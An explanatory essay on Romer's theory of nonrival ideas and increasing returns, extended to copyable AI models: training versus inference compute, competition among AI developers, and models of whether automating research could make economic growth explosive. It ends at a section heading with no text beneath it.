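# The Nonrivalry of Ideas: Romer's Growth Theory and Copyable AI

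## What did Romer show about ideas, and why does it matter for growth?

Growth theory tries to explain why output per person rises over decades and centuries. For a generation, its standard model was Robert Solow's 1956 model, in which saving and investment give each worker more machines. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, so lasting growth in living standards has to come from technological progress, but the model doesn't explain the pace of that progress. Paul Romer's explanation, published in 1990, earned him a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. It rests on a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry, which means that any number of people can use the same idea at once. The argument now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because a trained AI model is a file that is cheap to copy.

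### Rivalry and excludability

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, sorts goods by two separate properties. A good is rival if its use by one person or firm prevents its use by another, and nonrival if any number can use it at once without depleting it. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it by law, secrecy or technical means such as encryption. Rivalry is a physical property of the good, while excludability depends partly on the rules a society adopts. Romer recalled in *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years* that he took both terms from a public finance textbook by Cornes and Sandler, which he came across by accident while revising the paper.

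| Good | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine | Yes: one firm's use ties it up | Yes: the owner can refuse access |
| A space in a shopping-centre car park | Yes: one car fills it | In effect no: policing it costs too much for what it is worth |
| A patented design | No: any number of factories can follow it | In part: the patent stops others making the product but not learning from it |
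| Basic science | No: anyone can apply a result at any time | No: nobody can withhold a published result |

Romer's most important case is the patented design. An inventor with a patent on a widget can stop rivals from selling widgets, but anyone may read the patent application and use what they learn to design something else. A personal skill, such as Romer's example of the ability to add, is lost when its owner dies, but a design can survive its designer, so the number of designs per person can grow without limit.

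Romer's theory rests on three premises. The first is that technological change, by which he means better instructions for combining raw materials, is central to growth. For example, people once used iron oxide only as a pigment, but by the time Romer wrote, they were coating videotape with it. The second is that much of this change comes from people who respond to market incentives, even if academic scientists on government grants do not. The third, which he calls the most fundamental, is that instructions differ from other goods because once their creator has paid to develop them, everyone can use them repeatedly at no further cost. Together, the premises imply that growth depends on accumulating an input that is nonrival and partly excludable.

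### The replication argument

To double the output of a factory, a firm can build an identical one across the street, with identical machines and equally skilled workers. It does not have to invent the product a second time, since the new factory can follow the same instructions. Write output as F(A, X), where A stands for ideas and X for the complete list of rival inputs. For any scale factor k greater than 1,

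F(A, kX) = k·F(A, X).

If better ideas raise output at all, then scaling up the ideas along with everything else must do more than that:

F(kA, kX) > k·F(A, X).

Doubling all inputs, ideas included, more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale. The argument holds even if some rival input is too scarce for any firm to double, because scarcity limits how large X can get without changing the shape of F.

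Romer's example is a maker of hard disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (The paper mistakenly prints "trillion".) A second factory and another 100 workers raise output to 4 million megabytes with no more design work. If the firm instead spends 20,000 hours on the design, it gets a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories can make. Two factories and 200 workers then produce 200,000 of the better drives, or 6 million megabytes. Doubling every input has therefore tripled output. The second 10,000 hours of design added only 10 megabytes to the drive, compared with 20 from the first, but returns still increase because the improvement goes into every drive that either factory makes.

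In *Paul Romer*, a review of this work, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2019) compares an extra computer, which makes one worker more productive, with the code for the first spreadsheet, which could make any number of workers more productive. People have to divide machines among themselves but can all use the same idea, so income per person depends on the number of machines per person and the total stock of ideas.

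### Who pays for the idea?

Increasing returns conflict with the textbook account of markets. Under perfect competition, every firm takes the market price as given, and every input earns its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of it brings. But by Euler's theorem, the first equation above implies that these payments to the rival inputs add up to all of output. (Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k to 1 gives the sum of each rival input times its marginal product on the left, and F on the right.) For example, if Y = A·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3), with K for capital and L for labour, capital earns a third of output and labour earns two-thirds, which leaves nothing for whoever came up with A. Paying the owner of A its marginal product as well would take another Y. Similarly, if the disk-drive firm sold drives at marginal cost, its revenue would just cover wages and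 the interest on the factory, and it could never recover the cost of the 10,000 hours of engineering.

The economist Dietz Vollrath, in a post excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, listed three statements of which a theorist can keep only two: production has constant returns to rival inputs, owners of ideas receive some payment, and rival inputs earn their full marginal product. Romer gives up the last, so someone must have the market power to charge more than marginal cost. In his model, an inventor patents the design for a new kind of capital good, the patent's owner is the good's only supplier, and the markup on each unit pays for the design. Anyone may enter the business, so would-be suppliers bid the price of a design up to the present value of the profits it will bring, and nobody earns more than a normal return. Later researchers learn from the design for free, so the inventor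 captures only part of its value to society, and the market in the model does too little research.

Romer lists Joseph Schumpeter, Kenneth Arrow, Karl Shell and William Nordhaus among those who had already pointed out the difficulty. In his 2015 blog post *Euler's Theorem Denialism*, he recalls that Shell was using the proof in the late 1960s. Earlier growth models had mostly avoided the problem by making ideas free. Solow took technological progress as given, Shell at first had the government pay for it, and Arrow, in his model of learning by doing, treated knowledge as an accidental by-product of investment. None of these models allows for firms that deliberately do research. According to Jones, the closest forerunner was a 1973 paper by Shell, which connected replication to increasing returns and recognised that perfect competition could not pay for invention, but whose models never produced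 stable growth. Nordhaus had put temporary patent monopolies in a growth model as early as 1969. Romer's new contribution in 1990 was to start from nonrivalry and follow it through to a working model of a whole economy, with many small monopolists, free entry and deliberate research. He borrowed the pricing side from existing work on monopolistic competition.

### Boldrin and Levine's objection

Boldrin and Levine (2002), in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, dispute this starting point. They grant that one person's use of a theorem does not stop anyone else from using it, but call this irrelevant to economics. In their view, an idea has economic value only once it is embodied in a person, a machine or a good, and these embodied copies are rival and take resources to make. A program has to occupy memory on a particular computer, and someone who wants to make a wheel must first spend time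 looking at one and learning to carve it.

In Boldrin and Levine's model, an inventor starts with a single copy of the new good and sells it in a competitive market, without a patent. Buyers can consume it or use it to make more copies, which takes time. The price of the first copy reflects the discounted value of everything it will yield, and the inventor goes ahead whenever that price covers the cost of the invention. Faster copying doesn't necessarily eliminate the reward, because there is still only one copy at first and impatient buyers will pay for it. Cinemas, for example, earn money on a film's first run, and publishers on the hardcover. Boldrin and Levine conclude that patents and copyright do harm, and that even a tiny degree of rivalry overturns the standard results.

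Romer had anticipated part of this in 1990. He wrote that photocopying a design costs very little compared with creating it, and that his argument holds whether the cost of copying is zero or only close to zero. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), he objected to the version of the model that Boldrin and Levine published in 2008. He argued that their inventor is at first the only seller of the new good, and therefore a monopolist, and that she takes the price as given only because the model assumes she does. A more general form of the objection to nonrivalry is that an idea produces nothing without a reader's skill, so no input is nonrival. Romer answered in *The Assumptions in Growth Theory* that land produces no food without labour either, yet nobody infers that land does not exist.

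Romer has the stronger argument about growth. Boldrin and Levine agree that the first wheel costs vastly more than the second, and the replication argument requires little else. In another post, *Embedded Ideas and Economic Growth* (2015), Vollrath interprets their cases as ideas that are very hard to copy but still nonrival. Boldrin and Levine are more persuasive on policy, because a head start in the market probably does pay for some inventions without a patent. Romer considers the dispute over pricing minor compared with nonrivalry, and illustrates this with a calculation about mobile phones. On his assumptions, a monopoly markup that doubles the price cuts the social gain from the invention by a quarter, while expanding the market from a village of 100 people to a world of 10 billion multiplies the gain by 100 million.

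### From increasing returns to a growth rate

So far the argument explains how an idea can raise everyone's income. It does not settle how fast new ideas arrive. For that a model needs an idea production function, an equation for the growth of the stock of ideas. Romer's is

dA/dt = δ·H·A,

where H is the human capital at work in research, roughly the number of researchers weighted by their training, and δ is a constant for their productivity. Divide by A and the growth rate is δ·H. With H fixed, ideas grow exponentially, that is, at a constant percentage rate, so that each doubling takes as long as the one before. At 2% a year that is about 35 years.

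Romer's model produces steady growth only because A, the stock of ideas, enters the equation for new ideas with an exponent of exactly 1. Whenever the stock doubles, the number of new ideas that a researcher finds in a year must double too. If √A replaces A, the growth rate becomes δ·H/√A, which halves each time the stock quadruples, even though the production of goods has the same increasing returns as before. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the linear form for convenience and because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out. Jones adds that once a model assumes this linearity, steady growth no longer needs nonrivalry, because even if knowledge were rival, like machinery, incomes would keep rising as long as knowledge itself compounded at a fixed rate.

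Later evidence counts against the linear form. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that research effort in the United States rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2010s, or 4.3% a year. Under Romer's equation, the growth rate should also have risen 23-fold. Instead, productivity growth fell slightly, so growth per unit of research effort fell by a factor of 41. The same pattern appears in individual industries. For example, doubling the density of computer chips every two years or so came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

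Jones's remedy is a small change to the equation. In a slightly more general form it reads

dA/dt = R^λ·A^(1−β),

where R is research effort. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research, meaning how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows, and Romer's case is β = 0. The exponent λ measures how much of the gain survives when more researchers work at the same time; Jones sets it to 1, which means no loss. The growth rate of ideas is then R/A^β, and it stays constant only if R and A^β grow at the same pace. If research effort grows at rate n and ideas at rate g, this requires n = β·g, so

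g = n/β.

(If λ is below 1, the result is λn/β.) Bloom, Jones and colleagues put β at 3.1 for the US economy as a whole in the published version of their paper (2020). If research effort grows at 3% a year, ideas grow at 0.03/3.1, or just under 1% a year. Income per person grows at the same rate if output is proportional to A.

The figure of 3.1 is rough. It was 3.4 in the working paper, and in the *Online Appendix*, Bloom and colleagues (2019) get 2.5 or 2.6 when they use a different wage series to convert research spending into researchers. Those lower figures would raise the answer to about 1.2%. Estimates also vary widely by field, from about 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 on some measures of crop yields, but all the economy-wide estimates are far above zero.

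Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. In Romer's model, a one-off doubling of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. In Jones's model, the growth rate jumps and then falls back to n/β, but A stays higher than it would otherwise have been, by about 25% if β is 3.1, since 2^(1/3.1) is about 1.25. If research effort stops growing, the growth rate falls towards zero. Researchers' share of the population cannot rise forever, so long-run growth in this theory depends on population growth.

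Explosive, or hyperbolic, growth is growth whose rate keeps rising so that the modeled quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. With research effort fixed, it would require a negative β, so that each doubling of the stock of ideas more than doubled what a researcher could find. For example, if dA/dt = 0.02·A² and A starts at 1, growth begins at 2% a year, as in the exponential case. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. No economy could follow such an equation to the end, so in practice it describes growth that accelerates until something outside the equation stops it.

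With β near 3, a fixed number of researchers cannot cause this. Research effort would have to speed up as ideas accumulate. There is some precedent, since Jones cites work by Michael Kremer which found that growth rates rose with population size over thousands of years. A repeat would need research effort that can multiply much faster than people do, which AI that does research could provide.

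## Which parts of an AI model can everyone use at once, and which cannot?

Research effort can grow faster than the population only if there is a cheaper way to get another researcher than raising and educating one, and in 1990 there wasn't. Romer classed skills, such as the ability to add, as rival because a person who has one can't be in two places or work on many problems at once, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. A design can be used in many places and on many problems at once, and copying it costs less than creating it. Romer therefore counted what people have learned as human capital, H, separately from the stock of ideas, A.

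Training an AI model moves some human capital (H) into the stock of ideas (A). The training process adjusts a list of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs its tasks well. The finished list is a computer file, so once one model can add, its owner can make a second that can add for almost nothing. Romer already counted software as nonrival, but programmers mostly had to write out the rules a program followed. Nobody could write out complete rules for proving a new theorem or holding a conversation, so those skills stayed in people's heads. Training can produce such skills without anyone writing out the rules.

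### What the copies share

A file of weights does nothing until a computer runs it, and computers are rival because the chips running one copy of a model cannot do anything else at the same time. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI note in *Train Once, Deploy Many* (2025) that developers often train the most capable models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

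| Part | Rival? | How its owner can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | No: any number of developers can use it | Secrecy, until someone publishes it or takes it to a competitor |
| Weights | No: any number of computers can run the same file | Keeping the file on the owner's own servers |
| Chips and electricity | Yes: one job's use leaves less for the others | Refusing access |
| A running copy | Yes: its capacity goes to the requests it is handling | Charging for each request |
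| A proof the model writes | No: every mathematician can build on it | Not publishing it |
| A customer's call the model answers | Yes: the time spent on it helps one caller | Choosing which calls to take |

Boldrin and Levine's objection also applies to AI, since a model's weights are useless without chips to run them. But once the model is trained, its weights can be copied to more chips without training it again.

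In its October 2026 mathematics release, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers, which it sorted into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI could use the same weights for every attempt, whereas universities would have had to train 4,000 mathematicians individually to put one on each problem.

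Each attempt still needed its own computation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts that very roughly into $100 to $1,000 per result. Even at $1,000 each, all 4,000 attempts would have cost $4 million in total. A single hard problem can cost as much. OpenAI had earlier spent millions of dollars on computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

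The proofs themselves are nonrival. Leech and colleagues found that 42% come with complete code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Anyone can run that check and use the theorem without access to the model that found it.

### Why doubling the computation more than doubles the output

Erdil and Besiroglu work out what this combination of shared weights and separate running copies does to returns to scale. Let T be the computation that goes into training a model (training compute) and I the computation that goes into running its copies (inference compute). The output f(T, I) could be, for example, lines of code of a given quality. Their first assumption is that twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much:

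f(T, I) = g(T)·I,

where g(T) is the output that a model trained with T yields per unit of inference compute. This is Romer's replication argument with running copies in place of factories.

The second assumption is that a developer can save on one kind of compute by spending more on the other. It can train a small model for longer than usual, which makes every answer cheaper to produce. Or it can economise on training, let the model attempt each task several times and keep the best attempt. For any factor x,

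f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·x^c).

The exponent c determines how much extra inference compute makes up for a cut in training compute. A developer that cuts training compute to a tenth needs 10^c times as much inference compute to maintain its output, which is ten times as much if c is 1 and about three times if c is 0.5.

The equation holds for any x, so choose x = T. Training compute on the right-hand side becomes 1, and the first assumption then gives

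f(T, I) = f(1, I·T^c) = g(1)·I·T^c.

Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I·T^c. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2·2^c, which is 4 if c is 1 and about 2.8 if c is 0.5. If extra training didn't make a model more productive, c would be 0 and output would double.

Suppose c is 1 and a developer spends 10^26 operations on training and the same on inference. Doubling inference would double output by running twice as many copies. Doubling training instead would also double output, because each copy would get twice as much done with the same inference compute. Doing both takes twice the original total compute and yields four times the output, because the better training benefits every copy.

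Epoch AI's earlier research suggests values of c around 1, with substantial uncertainty. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) also uses a one-for-one exchange, but takes it from the same line of research, so it is not an independent estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu call the effect a source of increasing returns that human workers cannot provide. In Romer's terms, training compute buys a nonrival input, as design hours do, but that input now includes the worker's skill.

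Erdil and Besiroglu discuss three limits. The first is that more training can make up for less inference, or the reverse, only within a range that usually spans a few orders of magnitude. This limit matters less than it seems to, because doubling T and I together leaves their ratio unchanged. With c equal to 1, a developer can double both by first doubling T and halving I, which leaves output unchanged, and then quadrupling I, which quadruples output. During these steps, the ratio of T to I changes by at most a factor of four.

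A second, more serious limit is that every output needs some minimum of computation. A model needs at least about one arithmetic operation to produce a token, which is a word or a piece of one. If output per chip kept rising with the number of chips, the computation per token would eventually fall below that minimum. The increasing returns therefore end after some number of doublings, when further training stops improving performance on the task. We cannot tell from the formula alone how many doublings that is, and the number will differ from task to task.

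Prices are the third limit, because the formula measures only quantities. If a translation service quadruples its output and the price of a translation halves, its revenue only doubles.

### Keeping a copyable file from others

Weights are nonrival, but their owner can still exclude others. The leading AI companies mostly do so by keeping the weights on their own servers and selling only the model's answers.

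Other developers publish their weights, and some companies do both. OpenAI, which sells its strongest models only as a service, used 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b, or about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and then released the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can now run or adapt the model without repeating that training, and OpenAI cannot recall the copies. Users of a closed model depend on its owner for continued access. This is one reason people objected to the mathematics release, which made the proofs public but not the model. TechSpot reports that a committee of mathematicians advising OpenAI had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and that the company defended its decision to continue.

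Even closed weights are only partly excludable, because someone who steals the file gets the full result of the training run. Since the weights are nonrival, the owner still has a working model and may not notice the theft, but it loses its position as the only seller.

A competitor can imitate a model without having its file through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The competitor sends the stronger model many questions and trains a smaller model to imitate the answers. The imitation is imperfect, and the competitor has to pay for the answers and the training, but it avoids much of the cost of discovery. The seller can forbid distillation in its terms of service, close suspicious accounts and withhold the model's written reasoning, but it still has to give customers the answers they pay for.

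Training methods also spread. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on how it trained its V3 model. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for around $5 million.

### Recovering the cost of training

Training is a fixed cost in Romer's sense, because the developer pays it once however many copies it runs. If training costs F, running the model costs m per unit and the firm sells Q units, the average cost per unit is F/Q + m. If F is $1 billion and m is $1 per million tokens, a firm that sells 100 trillion tokens has an average cost of $11 per million, and one that sells ten times as many has an average cost of $2 per million. If competition pushed the price down to $1 per million, neither firm would recover any of its $1 billion training cost.

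The companies' accounts show large computing bills but don't isolate the fixed cost, F. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion. That is 55% of revenue, but not all of it is a fixed cost, because the compute is used to serve customers as well as to train models. The $80.7 billion net loss in the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) has little to do with training models or serving customers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) attributes it to a revaluation of notes after the company's stock rose, and gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. OpenAI's prices did not cover its costs in 2025,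 when it took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, according to reported accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

In Romer's model, an inventor pays for a design once and earns a markup on it forever, but an AI developer has to pay again for each new generation of models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that pace, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $14 billion in three years. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare AI developers to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent all its revenue from the machine on staying ahead, and needed a rescue by 1980.

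### Does one firm end up with the market?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI may be one, and Goldstein and Salib lay out the scholars' two arguments in order to reject them. First, training is expensive and answering a question is cheap, so a firm's average cost falls as it grows. Second, the leading firm collects the most data from its users, which improves its model and attracts more users.

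On cost alone, Narechania and Sitaraman are right, because two firms that divide the market pay F twice, while a single firm pays it once. Goldstein and Salib answer with the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm can. But a factory has a capacity limit because it is rival. A model's weights have no such limit, so their owner can serve more customers by adding chips.

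Goldstein and Salib have better arguments about how long a lead lasts. They cite research finding that better methods halve the cost of training a model of given quality every eight months. At that rate, a competitor could match a $1 billion model three years later for about $44 million. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, and DeepSeek reported just over $5 million for V3, which outperformed it the following year. Critics reply that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but point out that OpenAI's figure omits such costs too and that later developers can use DeepSeek's findings. They also doubt that user data helps a leader stay ahead, because much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks with checkable answers. Engineers can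 build such tasks without a large customer base.

Gundlach and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect followers to catch up. In the scaling law they use, the part of a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) that better training can remove is proportional to C^(−0.155), where C is the training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of what is left of that part, so the absolute gains shrink. They compare a developer whose budget grows about 3.6-fold a year with one whose budget stays at $1,000, where both benefit from better chips and methods. The richer developer's lead peaks after about three years, or about ten under an older scaling law, and then narrows.

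The calculation assumes that both models are learning to predict the same body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the calculation holds for reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things that no human text contains. This is awkward for Goldstein and Salib, who rely on a similar scaling law to explain why followers catch up and on reinforcement learning to explain why user data matters little.

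Prices are consistent with strong competition. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for GPT-5, the more capable model that replaced it in August 2025. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that models with open weights limit what the leading companies can charge, because a business can change suppliers by editing a configuration setting. In their 2026 comparison, a million output tokens cost $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, and $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that difference may reflect the higher cost of running a more capable model rather than markup. A gap that wide also shows that many customers do not regard the two as substitutes. A commenter on their essay, who co-wrote one of the proposals it discusses, cites a US government evaluation from May 2026 as evidence that Chinese open models are falling further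 behind.

The most likely outcome is close to Romer's own model, with several firms that each have a temporary monopoly on something slightly different. This depends on methods and outputs leaking from the leaders to their followers, and a firm that stopped the leak could hold its lead for much longer. Either way, Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect model developers to keep little of the profit. They think it will go to businesses that reorganise their work around AI and to companies that supply the scarcest rival input, such as the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC.

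## Would AI that can be copied make growth explosive?

For most of history, a better plough or crop fed a larger population, which contained more people who might think of the next improvement. In 1993, Michael Kremer built a growth model on this feedback loop to explain why the world's population had grown faster and faster over a million years. In his model, population rises in proportion to output, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. The evidence from the distant past is shaky, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) acknowledge in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that there is reasonable debate about both the early data and how closely such models fit them.

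The loop broke around 1900, when people in richer societies began having fewer children. Extra output then raised incomes instead of the number of potential inventors. AI workers could restore the loop, because more output can buy more chips to run more copies, some of which can do research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has doubled about every ten months, whereas research effort in the United States, growing at 4.3% a year, doubles about every 16 years.

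### Fast growth and accelerating growth

Replacing all workers with machines would make growth much faster but would not by itself make it accelerate. Suppose machines do all the work, including building more machines, and nobody has any new ideas. Output is then a·K, where K is the number of machines and a is what each one produces in a year. Doubling the machines doubles output, so returns are constant. If the economy invests a share s of its output and machines don't wear out, K grows at the rate s·a. With a = 0.5 and s = 0.4, K grows 20% a year, and that rate stays the same however many machines there are. For growth to accelerate, a has to keep rising, which takes better designs. Designs are nonrival, so a better one raises the output of every machine that uses it.

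Some of the disagreement about explosive growth comes from confusing steady growth with hyperbolic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when annual world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%, and steady growth can meet that definition. In one of their calculations, it does so without any technological progress if an AI worker as productive as the average American costs $15,000 and the economy saves at least a fifth of its income. Hyperbolic growth requires more, because the growth rate must keep rising.

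Whether it rises depends on how strongly research effort responds to new ideas. Suppose that effort grows as A^k, so that a 1% larger stock of ideas leads to k% more research. With λ = 1, the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = A^k·A^(1−β) = A^(1+k−β),

and the growth rate is A^(k−β). If k is less than β, growth slows as ideas accumulate. If k equals β, growth is steady, and if k is greater than β, it is explosive.

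For example, if k exceeds β by 1, then dA/dt = A². Rearranging this to dA/A² = dt and integrating from A = 1 at time 0 gives 1 − 1/A = t, or

A = 1/(1−t).

The stock of ideas reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it has no finite value at t = 1.

Even after an economy passes this threshold, the equation can take centuries to reach infinity. If growth starts at the rate g, it takes 1/((k−β)·g) years. With g at 2% a year, that is 50 years if k exceeds β by 1, and 500 years if it exceeds β by 0.1.

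Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* applies the same reasoning to an imaginary economy whose only product is computer chips, which AI makes. Let K be the stock of chips. A fraction q of them trains the model and the rest run copies that make more chips. Using the formula I·T^c for output, the economy follows two equations:

dK/dt = (1−q)·K·T^c

dT/dt = q·K.

In Epoch AI's worked example, c = 1, q = 1/2, and K and T both start at 1. Dividing one equation by the other gives dK/dT = T, so K = (T²+1)/2. The table compares this economy with one that stops training and uses every chip for production.

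| Time | Chips, with no further training | Chips, with half of them used for training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 399 |

The economy without training multiplies its chips by 2.7 in every period. The economy with training falls behind at first, because half its chips produce nothing immediately, but the better model then makes every remaining chip more productive. Its equations reach infinity at t = π, or about 3.14. Epoch AI presents this as a toy model, which assumes that chips never wear out, that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers, that AI can do everything involved in making a chip, and that further training always helps.

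### Is automating research enough?

AI may not take over all jobs at once. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which AI does the research but producing goods still requires people. The number of AI researchers then depends on how many chips the economy can afford. Output rises roughly in proportion to A, so k is about 1. With β around 3 for the economy as a whole, automating research alone would not sustain even steady growth if the population were constant.

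If the population grows at rate n, automated research raises long-run growth from n/β to n/(β−1), or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year with β = 3 and n = 1%. But Trammell and Korinek expect a period of rapid growth first. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US GDP, so spending on AI researchers could multiply before the rest of the economy limited it.

Copying could also lower β. Trammell and Korinek cite Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that average ability among researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research. An AI developer can avoid this decline by running more copies of its best model. Without the decline, Ekerdt and Wu's estimate implies a β of about 1.7, which is much lower than 3.1 but still higher than a k of 1.

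The result changes if AI also produces goods, because extra output then buys workers who produce still more output. Suppose output is A·K^a, with K now counting AI workers as well as other machines. If investment keeps K in proportion to output, then K is proportional to A^(1/(1−a)), and so

k = 1/(1−a).

If a is one-third, about capital's share of income today, k is only 1.5. For k to exceed 3.1, a must be above 0.68, the same threshold that Erdil and Besiroglu calculate. If AI replaced all human labour and only natural resources remained fixed, a would be about 0.95 and k about 20, since Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. The case for explosive growth is therefore much stronger if AI can do nearly every job than if it can only do research. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth as they define it,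 will happen by the end of the century.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones reached a similarly conditional result in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their models, automating research can raise the growth rate or even produce a singularity, a date at which output becomes infinite, but weak links can prevent this. Trammell and Korinek also describe a case from the paper's appendix in which automating part of research slows growth. In that model, invention takes two stages and AI speeds up only one. Rivals then replace each invention sooner, which shortens the monopoly whose profits would pay for the other stage, so fewer firms invest in that stage. Public funding might solve this problem, since it is one of incentives.

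### Several feedback loops at once

The figure of 3.1 for β is an average over the whole economy, and AI researchers would not have to work on everything at once. They could start with software and chips, where ideas seem to get harder to find more slowly and where each improvement allows more AI researchers to run. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these feedback loops in one model. Growth becomes explosive if

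f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)·β_A) > 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| f_Y | Share of labour's tasks in producing goods that AI does | 0 to 1 |
| f_S, f_H, f_A | Share of research tasks that AI does in software, in hardware and in the rest of the economy | 0 to 1 |
| β_S | Diminishing returns to software research | About 1 |
| β_H | Diminishing returns to hardware research | 0.2 |
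| β_A | Diminishing returns to other research | 3.1 |
| α | Capital's share of output | About 1/3 |

To see where the terms come from, suppose the AI workforce grows by 1%. Software research effort rises by f_S%, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S% more efficient, so the same chips can do that much more work. Similarly, hardware research gives f_H/β_H% more computation for each dollar spent on chips. Other research raises output, part of which pays for more chips. Dividing by 1−α accounts for the ordinary machines that higher output also pays for, which raise output again. AI workers who produce goods raise output directly, by f_Y% once the extra machines are counted. If the four effects add up to more than 1%, the original increase leads to a larger one, and each round is bigger than the last.

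The formula agrees with the simpler cases. If AI produces all goods but does no research, f_Y is 1 and the other terms are zero, so the sum is exactly 1 and growth is steady. If AI does all research outside software and hardware but nothing else, the sum is 1/(2/3 × 3.1), or 0.48, which is too low for explosive growth.

When software and hardware research are included, much less automation is enough:

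| Where AI does a share f of the tasks | Sum of the terms | Explosive if f is above |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | f·(1 + 1 + 5 + 0.48) = 7.48f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | f·(1 + 5) = 6f | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |

These percentages are lower than they may sound, but a task counts as automated only if more copies of the AI can do more of it without more people. A chatbot that helps an engineer write faster does not automate the engineer's task in this sense.

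Davidson and colleagues also run a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector, the model reaches a singularity within six years. At those levels of automation, the terms add up to 1 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.02 = 1.32, well above the threshold.

The low thresholds depend mostly on β_H, since hardware contributes 5 of the 7.48 in the first row. If β_H were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 29%, and hardware research alone would have to be fully automated just to reach the threshold. Doubling β_S to 2 would raise the 13% only to 14%. But in the simulation, β_S matters most. If it were 1.5, the sum would be 0.99, and growth would not explode at those levels of automation.

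Both estimates are uncertain. The low estimate of β_H comes from the history of computer chips, whose efficiency improved about five times as fast as the number of chip researchers grew. Trammell and Korinek point out that this comparison assumes chip research did not benefit from other industries. If better lenses, chemicals and design software contributed, the true β_H is higher. For software, they cite evidence that the computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly. That puts β_S just below 1, so a modest error could mean the true value is above 1.

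The research organisation Forethought estimates that once AI research is automated, each loop's chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself is about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The 50% estimate fits a β_S of about 1. The 65% estimate is lower than the formula suggests, because fully automated hardware research has a strength of 5 in the formula and needs only 1 to sustain acceleration.

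### How far has AI automated AI research?

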